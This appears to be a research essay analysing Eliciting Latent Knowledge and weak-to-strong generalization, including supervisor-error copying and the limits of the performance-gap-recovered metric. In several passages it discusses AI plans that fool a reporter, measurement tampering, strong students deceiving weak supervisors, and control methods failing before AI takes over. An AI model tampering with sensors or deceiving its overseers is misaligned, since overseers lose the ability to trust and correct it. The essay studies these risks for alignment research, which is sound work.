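- each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fooling plan, independently of the others;
- every fooling plan gets a higher rating than every other plan;
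- the search looks at 5,000 plans and picks the one with the highest rating.

The search then picks a fooling plan unless there are none among the 5,000:

$$P(\text{fooling plan chosen}) = 1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

This reporter would fail on only 0.1% of randomly drawn plans, but the owner loses the diamond 99.3% of the time when the search is running.

| Plans searched | Chance that the chosen plan is a fooling plan |
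|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

These results depend heavily on the assumption that plans are sampled independently at random. Real searches often try small variations on the same idea, so their plans aren't independent. If the 5,000 plans consist of 100 families of 50 near-copies, and each family fools the reporter either every time or never, the row for 100 plans applies and the chance drops to 9.5%. But a search that uses the ratings to improve its plans step by step could find fooling plans much faster than random sampling would.

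The assumption about ratings is even more important. Suppose 500 of the plans keep the diamond safe and look exactly as good as the fooling ones, of which we'd expect about five. If the search breaks ties at random, it picks a fooling plan only about 1% of the time. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects something worse because a faked scene can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. This seems more plausible for a vague and ambitious goal than for a diamond on a pedestal, where there is a limit to how good the picture can get.

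Under the original assumptions, the risk stays below 1% only if fewer than about 1 in 500,000 plans are fooling plans. To establish that with 95% confidence by random testing, someone would have to check about 1.5 million plans, find no failures, and know what really happened to the diamond in each one.

The weak-to-strong scores come from fixed test sets, without a search for questions that the student gets wrong. This is probably harmless for a model that will only answer ordinary science questions. It is more of a problem for a reward model, because developers then train a chatbot to score highly on it, and that training amounts to a search for replies that the reward model overrates.

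### What the average-case standard has going for it

Every method currently fails the worst-case standard. ARC wrote in its prize announcement that it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. Knowing this is useful to someone looking for a perfect method, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two imperfect ones. The developer can use mean scores to rank them and to check whether this year's method is better than last year's.

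Average-case evidence also comes from real networks. Christiano admits that the failure stories used as counterexamples involve models doing things like simulating low-level physics, which "is not the kind of thing that a neural network would learn in practice." The defence of using them, as with the Bayes nets, is that a method which can't handle simple reasoning is unlikely to handle a messier kind. This is a decent reason to distrust a method that fails on paper, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail on an actual network.

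Researchers also can't determine the cost of alignment through theory alone. Christiano gives the example of an argument that alignment adds only a bounded amount to the cost of training. Developers would badly want to know whether the total is 1.01 times the original cost or 101 times, and they would have to measure it.

ELK may also turn out to be easy. Christiano and colleagues describe this as one of two views implicitly held by people who are generally optimistic about alignment. On this view, models trained on questions that people can answer will also answer harder ones honestly, or some other practical technique will work, and badly mismatched concepts will never really come up. On the other view, ELK will eventually be a problem for superintelligent systems, but weaker AIs can help solve it first. Christiano and colleagues prefer not to rely on either view, but they don't claim to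 have refuted them, and ARC's prize announcement accepts that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice."

If the easy view is right, we would learn that from average-case experiments. *My research methodology* gives a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work matters.

Christiano's more recent estimates also offer little support for the worst-case approach. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on becoming ARC's executive director again, Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano explains in a reply to a commenter that "break down" means developers can no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Even if the methods could work in principle, developers might apply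 them too badly to prevent a disaster, which Christiano considers one of the main arguments against spending effort on a project like ARC. In the same post, Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that the large majority of alignment work should now go toward building scientific understanding, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. None of these numbers estimates whether ELK is easy, and the 10% can't be compared with the 50% from 2021 because ARC's goals have changed. But they do suggest that someone can take the worst case very seriously and still think most of the work should be about how models actually behave.

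### Who has called ELK "average-case"?

Christiano and colleagues call their problem "worst-case ELK" because a solution has to work however training shapes the model's internals. Others have since applied "average-case" to ELK or weak-to-strong generalization, but have meant different things by it.

Researchers at Redwood used the phrase "average-case narrow ELK" in 2023, in connection with measurement tampering, where an AI makes several sensors report a good result that never happened. They argued that a way to detect tampering would solve average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases, namely those where people can measure the outcome reliably unless something interferes with the sensors. One reader doubted that anyone could build such reliable measurements for most of the important tasks. The researchers didn't define "average-case", but their argument makes the meaning fairly clear. They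 wanted to stop training from systematically rewarding tampering, and could tolerate some tampering if the detector learned from its failures and eventually reduced the rate to zero. They discussed rare catastrophic failures separately, as these would need more reliable detection. Their average is therefore over the inputs that a system receives in use, and it makes sense where each mistake does little enough harm that the detector can learn from it.

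The 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* gives the "target case" of weak-to-strong generalization as "Average Case", which describes the kind of world the work is for and implies nothing about mean scores or ELK. Arb Research, which produces the review, explains that an agenda's target case is the part of the range of possible alignment difficulty in which the agenda is meant to help, a scheme it takes from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, pretraining already gives models good values and their written reasoning is faithful. In the worst case, power-seeking is rife and models hide messages from their overseers. Arb Research defines a pessimistic case in between but doesn't define "average", which it applies to agendas as different as filtering training data and testing for dangerous capabilities. Presumably it means a world of middling difficulty. The review labels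 its *Heuristic explanations* entry, which covers ARC's current agenda, "Worst Case".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now also uses "average case" to mean an average over models. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any network design, some method of analysing a network's weights can estimate its behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs. In the average-case version, the estimate has to be good on average over networks with random weights. ARC already has a method that often beats sampling for one simple kind of network.

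A trained network is very different from a random one, so the average-case version doesn't cover the networks that people care about. ARC hopes to extend it to trained networks by recording the structure that training adds, until the network looks like a typical member of some narrower family. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine its whole network.

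The researchers work under a rule never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, an assumption that any benchmark average relies on. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to believe that the average loss is low. According to the account, ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example of using structure in this way that it fully understands, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

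## What happens when the supervisor's errors are easy to imitate?

Pretraining text contains many human judgements, in forum arguments, exam answers and product reviews, and a model that predicts this text well has to predict the bad judgements too. Very little of the text shows how a particular small language model answers science questions. A strong student in a weak-to-strong experiment may therefore avoid copying its supervisor's errors partly because it never learned to predict them, and a student with human supervisors would not have this protection.

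Burns and colleagues describe this as a difference in imitation saliency and warn that it may inflate their results. Their main experiments don't remove the difference, but in several smaller experiments they made the supervisor's errors easier or harder to copy.

### Large students copy less than small ones

In the main experiments, students pick up some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, which is possible only if the two share some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%.

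Copying also seems to increase during training. When the student is much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rises and then falls well before the end of the first pass through the training data. It can't be memorizing examples at that stage, so it is presumably learning the supervisor's systematic errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

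Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with their supervisor than smaller students do, especially on questions the supervisor gets wrong. This happens even though larger students have more capacity and train on the same objective of matching the supervisor's labels. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited, and point to similar findings from knowledge distillation, where researchers train one network to reproduce another's outputs.

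This trend has at least two possible explanations. Larger models encode more of the right answers, so the truth may be easier for them to learn. Or the small model's errors may follow patterns that are largely unfamiliar to a larger model. The first explanation would still give some reason for optimism about human supervisors, but the second wouldn't, because human errors could be quite familiar to a large model. Telling the two apart requires varying only how easy the errors are to imitate.

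### Errors that a student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues tested easily imitated supervisors using linear probes on SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. The probes took as input the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. Each supervisor could use only an initial subset of the activation features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could copy any supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra features. Supervisor accuracy ranged from 57.6% with 10 features to 84.5% with 1,000. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions and then labelled 13,000 others for the student.

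The students barely improved on their supervisors. Burns and colleagues then made new labels by randomly flipping enough of the true ones to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves, because they had no way to predict which ones were flipped.

They also combined the two kinds of error by flipping up to a tenth of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features, which was right 80.3% of the time. Flipping a tenth lowers the labels' accuracy to about 74% (0.9 × 80.3% + 0.1 × 19.7%), but the students still reached roughly the original supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on those labels beats them by about six points while presumably keeping most of the supervisor's systematic errors. If the labels came from people, the student would be a human simulator that didn't make careless mistakes.

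There is a tidy mathematical account of this, which Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, build on. Suppose a student can represent only certain functions, such as weighted sums of fixed features, and fits its supervisor's labels as closely as it can with unlimited data. Write the labels as the truth plus an error $e$. The error splits into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it cannot, $e_{\text{out}}$. If the student can also represent the truth, then for squared error

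$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

and the student's gain is exactly $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$. Take a supervisor with a total error of 5. If 4 of the 5 lies outside what the student can represent, the student's error is 1. If only 1 lies outside, it is 4. The supervisor is equally good in both cases. And a student that can represent every one of its supervisor's errors gains nothing.

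This explanation fits the probe experiment well but not the trend with size, since a larger network can represent more yet copies fewer of the supervisor's errors. The formula assumes a linear student and unlimited data. In a real network trained on a few thousand labels, copying probably depends on which patterns training finds quickly, which is closer to what "saliency" means.

Burns and colleagues also tried different errors on fully fine-tuned language models. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same accuracy as an ordinary weak supervisor's but different mistakes. In one set they flipped labels at random. In the others they flipped the labels on the longest questions, the shortest, the ones the strong ceiling model was least sure of, or the ones it got right with most confidence. PGR varied widely between these sets. With random flips, students often kept improving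 throughout training. With a real weak model's labels, they often improved and then began to copy its errors. This happened much faster when the errors were all on the longest questions, a pattern that is very easy to learn.

A student can copy its supervisor most easily when the supervisor's answer is already in the prompt. In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's label to every question, worded as the questioner's own opinion and followed by a question asking what the model thinks. They tried this with both ordinary fine-tuning and their confidence loss, which rewards the student for being sure of its own answers.

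| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.002 is a gain of 0.06 percentage points. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average gain is close to zero.

The student had the same pretraining and the same labels as before, so its knowledge hadn't changed. This is good evidence that the usual gains depend on the supervisor being hard to copy. The test doesn't measure how hard it would be to copy a person. Reading a word off the prompt takes almost no computation, whereas ELK's human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Human supervision lies somewhere between this test and the main experiments, depending on how well models predict people.

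### How well do models predict people?

Language models get better at predicting how people respond as they grow. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 models that differed in size and training compute but shared an architecture and a source of training text. The models had to predict how demographic groups answered an international values survey, what people chose in psychology experiments, and how participants in a long-running American study answered its latest round. Prediction error fell steadily with compute on all three, and compute explained between 85% and 97% of the differences between models. Burns and colleagues saw the opposite trend with the errors of small models.

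However, larger models were no better at matching human biases such as risk aversion, or the habit of applying what one has learned about rewards in one task to a related one. When models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on these tasks, the larger ones weren't clearly better either. A human simulator has to reproduce people's systematic errors as well as their sensible judgements, and some of those errors may be among the last things that models learn to predict. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters and are well behind today's best, so this could already have changed.

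*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' ability to predict how groups of people respond is improving but far from complete. The best model tested scored 40.8 out of 100. Scores rose with model size but not when models did more computation before answering, and models were particularly bad at predicting the responses of specific demographic groups.

In most of this work, a model predicts people's behavior from a short description. A strong student also trains on thousands of its supervisor's labels. That should make the supervisor's errors easier to copy, so these scores probably understate the risk.

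Models also make some of the same errors as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in a simple problem about cause and effect can lead both people and language models to answer incorrectly. Both do well on a question where the soup gets warmer, but worse when the soup is on the table and the right word is "colder". A student can make this mistake without modeling its supervisor. It may also have no better answer to elicit, in which case the mistake isn't a failure of ELK. An error that the student shares with its supervisor is therefore not enough to show copying.

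### Which supervisor best stands in for a person?

Small language models are still the usual choice of supervisor, including in the 2026 experiments by Wen and colleagues, because they take little compute to run and can label any task for which researchers have an answer key. Their mistakes also resemble those of human learners to some extent. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares language models' errors with real students' answers to 3,202 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that erred at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer in a third of its errors. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, picked it in 51.6% of its errors, and larger models did so in up to 59%. That is some reason to think small models are a reasonable substitute for novices, but it doesn't address the difference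 in saliency. It might still be much harder for a student model to learn when a small model will err than when a person will.

With artificial errors, researchers can choose exactly how easy the supervisor is to imitate, but it is hard to make the errors realistic. Burns and colleagues point out that students generalize well from labels with random noise, but that such noise is a poor imitation of human error. A shortcut that people use, such as trusting a confident tone, might be more realistic. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses shortcuts like this mathematically, in a setting where the shortcut works for most examples and fails for a minority. When the minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's and the student's training data, the student can do better than its supervisor at ignoring the shortcut, and its advantage grows as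 the two models become less similar. But if the shares are very different, say 40% and 10%, the student may not improve on its supervisor at all. Researchers who keep the two datasets alike could therefore miss a failure that appears when a supervisor labels unfamiliar material.

Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models to see whether the results look similar. Children make human errors that adults can easily find, but models don't yet imitate children very well. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil was supposed to keep a fixed set of misconceptions, such as a faulty way of subtracting. They looked at 130 conversations in which the simulation had slipped. In most of the slips in the subtraction and science lessons, the "child"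 knew or worked out too much.

Xu and colleagues then retested some of these situations on five model configurations. GPT-5.3, which had produced the original slips, repeated them in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 70–90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. These figures don't measure how often models slip in general, because the researchers picked cases where a model had already failed. But more capable models generally slipped less. If that continues, a child's errors will become easier to copy as the student gets stronger, again the reverse of the trend with small-model supervisors. The models were following a written description of a child, and fine-tuning on a real child's labels might give a different result.

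In practice, developers use human annotators as supervisors. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared them with a small model. They split a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies into two parts and trained a model with 125 million parameters on the first. They trained two versions of each student on the second part, one with the crowd workers' labels and one with the small model's. A separate large reward model scored the students' replies.

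| Student's parameters | Score with human labels | Score with small-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.63 | 4.84 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.39 | 5.59 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.19 | 6.65 |
| 13 billion | 6.69 | 6.91 |

The small model was slightly better every time. Where it disagreed with the crowd workers, Tao and Li judged nearly half of its choices to be better. One plausible reason is that crowd workers make careless mistakes, and a small model trained on many of their labels can't reproduce the ones that follow no pattern.

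On average, small models may well be good substitutes for people when judging chat preferences. But the small model learned from human labels, so it could have picked up any bias that the crowd workers shared. If the reward model used for scoring had the same bias, the scores wouldn't reveal it. Tao and Li also had no strong ceiling or independent answer key, so their results can't show whether the students copied avoidable human errors.

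Researchers could also choose a supervisor for how closely its errors match the student's. This takes a measure of similarity that allows for chance, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. A simple one, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* extends, is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $c$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would have $c_{\text{chance}} = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If the observed share is 0.91, then $\kappa = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5$. The extended version also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

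Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Where the supervisor was wrong but the strong model fine-tuned on true labels was right, students gave the right answer 71.9% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, this means they gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28% of the time despite being able to do better, and these are the errors that most resemble a human simulator's.

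"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" also compares 130 language models and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. A strong model supervised by another strong model may therefore be able to correct few of its supervisor's errors. Such pairs are realistic for a future in which AI systems label each other's training data, but they are a poor test of whether the student copies its supervisor's errors, since it would make many of the same errors without any supervision.

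Human novices labelling questions that experts can check seem the best supervisors for the comparison with ELK. A model could have learned about their errors in pretraining, and the experts' answers show when the student could have done better. Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching, an existing proposal of this kind for testing ways to improve human oversight. Researchers would also need the expert answers to compare supervisors. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same questions and the same supervisors' labels, where only the true labels differ. In one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Without any true labels, researchers could not tell which situation they were in.

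### A student with no hypothesis for its teacher's mistakes

A student that can't represent a fair coin can't match a teacher's mixture of heads and tails, and the same may apply to a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Suppose 90% of a weak teacher's outputs show the behaviour its developers intended and 10% show something bad. A student that can represent only "always behave well" and "always behave badly" will learn to always behave well, because that fits more of the teacher's outputs, and will therefore surpass its teacher.

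EleutherAI gives a related Bayesian account, in which a learner starts with prior odds on each hypothesis and updates them on evidence. The labels are evidence for the weak model's habits over the truth, but the student's prior strongly favours the truth. On this account, the student can learn the truth even if the wrong hypothesis is available to it, as long as its prior against that hypothesis outweighs the evidence from the labels.

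It is easy to work out how long such a prior would last. Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time and its errors are systematic. One hypothesis is that the labels are true apart from random slips in 10% of cases. The other is that each label is exactly what this supervisor would say, which predicts every label with certainty. On average, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by

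$$e^{-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)} \approx e^{0.325} \approx 1.38$$

If the student starts at a million to one against copying, the odds are about even after 43 labels, since $\ln(10^6)/0.325 \approx 42.5$. If it starts at ten to one against, because it already has a good model of this kind of supervisor, the odds are about even after seven. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of labels in a real training set.

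Real networks clearly don't learn this way, or the students in the main experiments would have copied their supervisors almost perfectly. Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments to a network and doesn't compare complete hypotheses. But the calculation does show why a student is poorly protected against imitating its supervisor if the only safeguard is that the hypothesis "what the supervisor would say" is missing or very unlikely. That hypothesis has to stay out of reach throughout training, and a student that models people well has "what a person would say" from the start. Larger models could also come to have "what a small model would say" from the start if more of small models' output ends up in their training text.

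The argument is stronger when the teacher's mistakes are random. A student that represents the 90–10 mixture perfectly still assigns a higher probability to the good answer on every question. It reproduces the bad behaviour only if developers sample its answers in proportion to their probabilities, and they can avoid this by always taking the most likely one. Taking the most likely answer doesn't help with systematic errors, where the wrong answer is the most likely label for the question.

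A good model of the supervisor could also help if training used it to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues describe a method of this kind that their Claude agents came up with. It estimates how the weak model's error rate depends on the question, combines that estimate with the preferences the strong model had before fine-tuning, and trains the student on the corrected labels. This is the method that made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues found that the larger model's initial preferences were too weak to correct much, though they suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. The method needs the strong model's preferences to be independent of the supervisor's. That could be hard to achieve with human supervisors, because a model pretrained on human text may give the common human answer when simply asked a question, even if it has the knowledge to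 do better.

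## What does the performance gap recovered show about what the student learned?

A student can beat its supervisor just by avoiding the supervisor's careless mistakes. Its PGR is then positive even if it repeats all of the supervisor's systematic errors, as ELK's human simulator would. PGR depends on how many questions the student gets right, not which ones. Distinguishing this student from one that avoids the systematic errors requires checking which questions it gets wrong.

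### Two students with the same score

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the strong ceiling is 100%. The supervisor gets 800 right. Of its 200 mistakes, 150 are systematic and 50 are random.

One student perfectly simulates the supervisor's systematic beliefs. It makes the same 150 errors but none of the slips, so it scores 85%. Another student also gets 150 questions wrong, but its errors fall evenly across the test, whether or not the supervisor was right. It scores 85% too, and both students have a PGR of

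$$\frac{85 - 80}{100 - 80} = 0.25$$

| | Simulator | Independent student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| PGR | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Supervisor's mistakes that it repeats | 150 of 200 (75%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Supervisor's correct answers that it gets wrong | 0 of 800 | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Overall agreement with the supervisor | 95% | 71% |

If the labels came from people, the simulator would be a human simulator of a less noisy human. A student can therefore have a positive PGR and still have the failure that ELK is about. Burns and colleagues trained students on labels from an easily copied supervisor with random errors added, and those students behaved much like this simulator.

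How good a perfect simulator looks depends on the share of questions on which the supervisor slips, and on the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR of a perfect simulator} = \frac{\text{share of random slips}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

In the example, the PGR is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. The same simulator would have a PGR of 0.5 if the ceiling were 90%, and a perfect 1 if it were 85%.

A high PGR can still rule out a lot of copying. A student can't repeat more of its supervisor's mistakes than it makes mistakes in total, so

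$$\text{share of mistakes repeated} \leq \frac{1 - \text{student accuracy}}{1 - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

When the ceiling is 100%, the right-hand side is just 1 − PGR, so a student with a PGR of 0.9 repeats at most a tenth of the supervisor's mistakes. The guarantee is much weaker on tasks with low ceilings. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 75%, a student with a PGR of 1 still gets 25% of the questions wrong, so it could repeat up to 62.5% of the supervisor's mistakes.

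### Which mistakes does the student repeat?

Researchers can separate the two students by measuring agreement twice, on the questions that the supervisor gets right and on those it gets wrong. Call these agreement rates $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$, and let $s$ be the supervisor's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so

$$\text{student accuracy} = s \, a_{\text{right}} + (1 - s)(1 - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

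The simulator's accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the independent student's is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.85. PGR uses only this total, which many other pairs of agreement rates would also produce.

Burns and colleagues report agreement split in this way. They found that their confidence loss makes students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because the students repeat fewer mistakes. In a handful of settings, a student's overall agreement with its supervisor even fell below its accuracy on the true labels. On yes-or-no questions, this happens exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes, which follows from subtracting the two quantities:

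$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1 - s)(1 - 2a_{\text{wrong}})$$

Someone with only the overall figures can still learn something about copying if they look at agreement as well as accuracy.

The rate of repeated mistakes needs a baseline, because some questions are hard for both models. A strong model fine-tuned on true labels never sees the supervisor's answers, but it will still repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes. If it repeats 30% of them and the student repeats 45%, only the extra 15 points are evidence that the student learned errors from its labels. The 28% in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* excludes these shared mistakes, because Goel and colleagues counted only questions that the model trained on true labels gets right. Some of that 28% could still be due to chance, since two training runs on identical labels would also disagree on some questions.

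A low rate of repeated mistakes shows that the student isn't copying this particular supervisor. It could still be simulating someone better informed.

### Accuracy over the course of training

A student's PGR also depends on when training stops. The accuracy of a much larger student often rises and then falls, so it can have the same PGR before and after the peak. The later version has had more time to fit the supervisor's errors and is presumably closer to being a simulator.

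Finding the peak requires true labels, so Burns and colleagues also tried stopping without them, at the point where the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out questions. On the language tasks, this recovered only about a third of the 15 points of PGR that students lost by training past the peak. That makes sense, because a student that starts copying the supervisor's systematic errors matches held-out weak labels better while its true accuracy falls. Burns and colleagues also note that the peaks may be slightly too high, since they picked the best of several noisy accuracy readings.

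The stopping rules also differed between tasks. Students trained for up to two passes through the language data, with early stopping on weak labels. They trained for five passes on chess and one on reward modeling, with no early stopping. Comparing PGR across the three tasks therefore partly compares training schedules.

With unlimited data, ordinary training should drive PGR all the way to zero. Suppose the supervisor labels a certain question "yes" with probability $q$, and the student gives "yes" a probability of $p$. The student's expected training loss on that question is

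$$-q \ln p - (1 - q) \ln(1 - p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A supervisor that is a fixed network gives the same answer every time it sees the same question, so for its final yes-or-no labels $q$ is always 0 or 1. Given enough data, a student that can represent everything its supervisor does will reproduce every label.

People are different because some of their slips are random. If someone would normally answer "yes" to a question but hits the wrong key 5% of the time, then $q$ is 0.95 and the student's most likely answer is still "yes". With unlimited labels from such a person, the student would become the simulator from the example, with a PGR of 0.25. So a student naively trained on human labels could level off at a positive PGR and still be a perfect human simulator.

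When the supervisor is a small model, calling its errors "random" can only mean that they are too irregular for the student to learn from the labels it has. With ten times as much data, the student might learn them, and the same two models could then give a lower PGR. A positive result from naive fine-tuning is therefore partly a measure of how far the student still is from fitting its labels completely.

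### Which ceiling?

The strong ceiling is supposed to represent what the strong model knows, but it depends on how researchers train the comparison model. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the large model extra practice at predicting the text of chatbot conversations before training reward models, without any information about which replies people preferred. This improved the students, but it also improved models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues had to compare the students with a new, higher ceiling. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, though the gain would have looked larger against the old ceiling.

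The ceiling model can also be wrong, even though it is trained on true labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) tests a theory that predicts a student's gain from how much it disagrees with its supervisor. The measured gains were consistently smaller than predicted. One reason was that the theory assumes the strong model can represent the right answers exactly, but even strong models trained on true labels still had noticeable test error. The results fit the theory better when the best strong model's answers replaced the true ones.

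The choice matters even more when the test questions come from a new dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models trained on weak labels from one dataset and tested on another. On the original dataset, a method called ANCHOR scored 0.11 points above the strong ceiling on average. On new datasets, it scored 5.45 points below a strong model trained on true labels from those datasets, while other methods scored between 6.27 and 8.05 points below.

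Weak labels account for only 0.23 points of that shortfall. A strong model trained on true labels from the original dataset also fell short, by an average of 5.22 points. Depending on the comparison, ANCHOR recovers slightly more than the whole gap, falls well short, or loses almost nothing. For ELK, the 5.22 points are more worrying than the 0.23, because a reporter always has to move from questions that people can label to questions they can't.

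*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also considers a strong model trained directly on the few available true labels, a comparison that a developer might care about. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, so the student's PGR is 0.5. If the strong model reaches 80% when trained on the labels that the supervisor learned from, the developer would do better without the weak supervisor.

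### Small gaps and noisy ratios

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling performance, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 71%, a student at 73% has a PGR of 3 and one at 69% has a PGR of −1. Burns and colleagues summarize their language results with the median across tasks, which a few extreme ratios can't change much.

Small test sets make this worse. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares results on 500 math problems with results on a larger set of 5,000:

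| Test set | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 problems | 11.4% | 19.6% | 8.2 points |
| 5,000 problems | 9.34% | 20.12% | 10.78 points |

The paper concludes that the smaller set is reliable enough because the method's results were similar on both sets. But a student that scored 15.5% on each set would have a PGR of 0.50 on one and 0.57 on the other. With 500 questions, a score of 15.5% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is about 0.2 of PGR when the gap is 8.2 points. With 5,000 questions, it would be about 0.05. Using the same questions for all three models cancels some of this noise, but a 0.1 difference between methods on the smaller set is probably worth testing again.

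### Choosing methods with the answer key

Noise matters more when researchers try many methods and keep the best. Suppose someone tests 20 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.2, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.39 on average, even though no method is better than the others.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods. They held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks, which reduced the risk of choosing a method that had done well by luck. But they still used true labels to choose the methods, and nobody will have those labels for questions beyond human understanding.

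More unlabelled data can't replace true labels. Li and Cai prove that, in their linear setting, no rule for deciding whether a student has beaten its supervisor can do better than a coin flip in the worst case without true labels. They also show that the number of labels needed to choose between supervisors doesn't have to grow with the size of the student's representation. But people must still provide some labels, and they can't do that for ELK's hardest questions.

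Another option is to have a strong language model do the grading. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges and found that all of them gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Such a judge could therefore give a student a higher score for sharing the judge's errors, and the problem would not be visible in the resulting PGR.

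### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

Two studies look at where a student's errors fall, and in particular at questions that the weak model can't judge well.

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong models on a weak model's judgements about which of two replies was less harmful, and added a competing goal. In one version, the training loss pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 examples that favored helpful replies. The competing goal made the student get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The deception score is the share of these errors that fell on questions where the strong model knows the answer and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after fine-tuning on true labels, it gives the right answer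 a probability of at least 75%.

In the reward-modeling experiments, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. Scores rose as the gap between the student and the supervisor grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger students are more likely to deceive weaker supervisors.

Despite its name, the "deception score" can be above zero without any deception. If the losses fell at random and 30% of the questions were of the relevant kind, the score would be about 0.3. For one supervisor, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions, so the losses aren't simply random.

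A less interesting explanation is also possible. Where the weak model is unsure, its label is a probability close to 50%, so a competing goal can more easily change the student's answer. The pattern persisted when students saw only the weak model's choices, without probabilities, but those choices are more often wrong on questions the weak model doesn't know, so they still guide the student badly there. Training only on the weak model's correct and confident labels didn't lower the scores either, which fits this explanation because the student then gets no guidance on the questions at issue. Having the weak model train a medium-sized model, which then supervised the strong one, did help somewhat.

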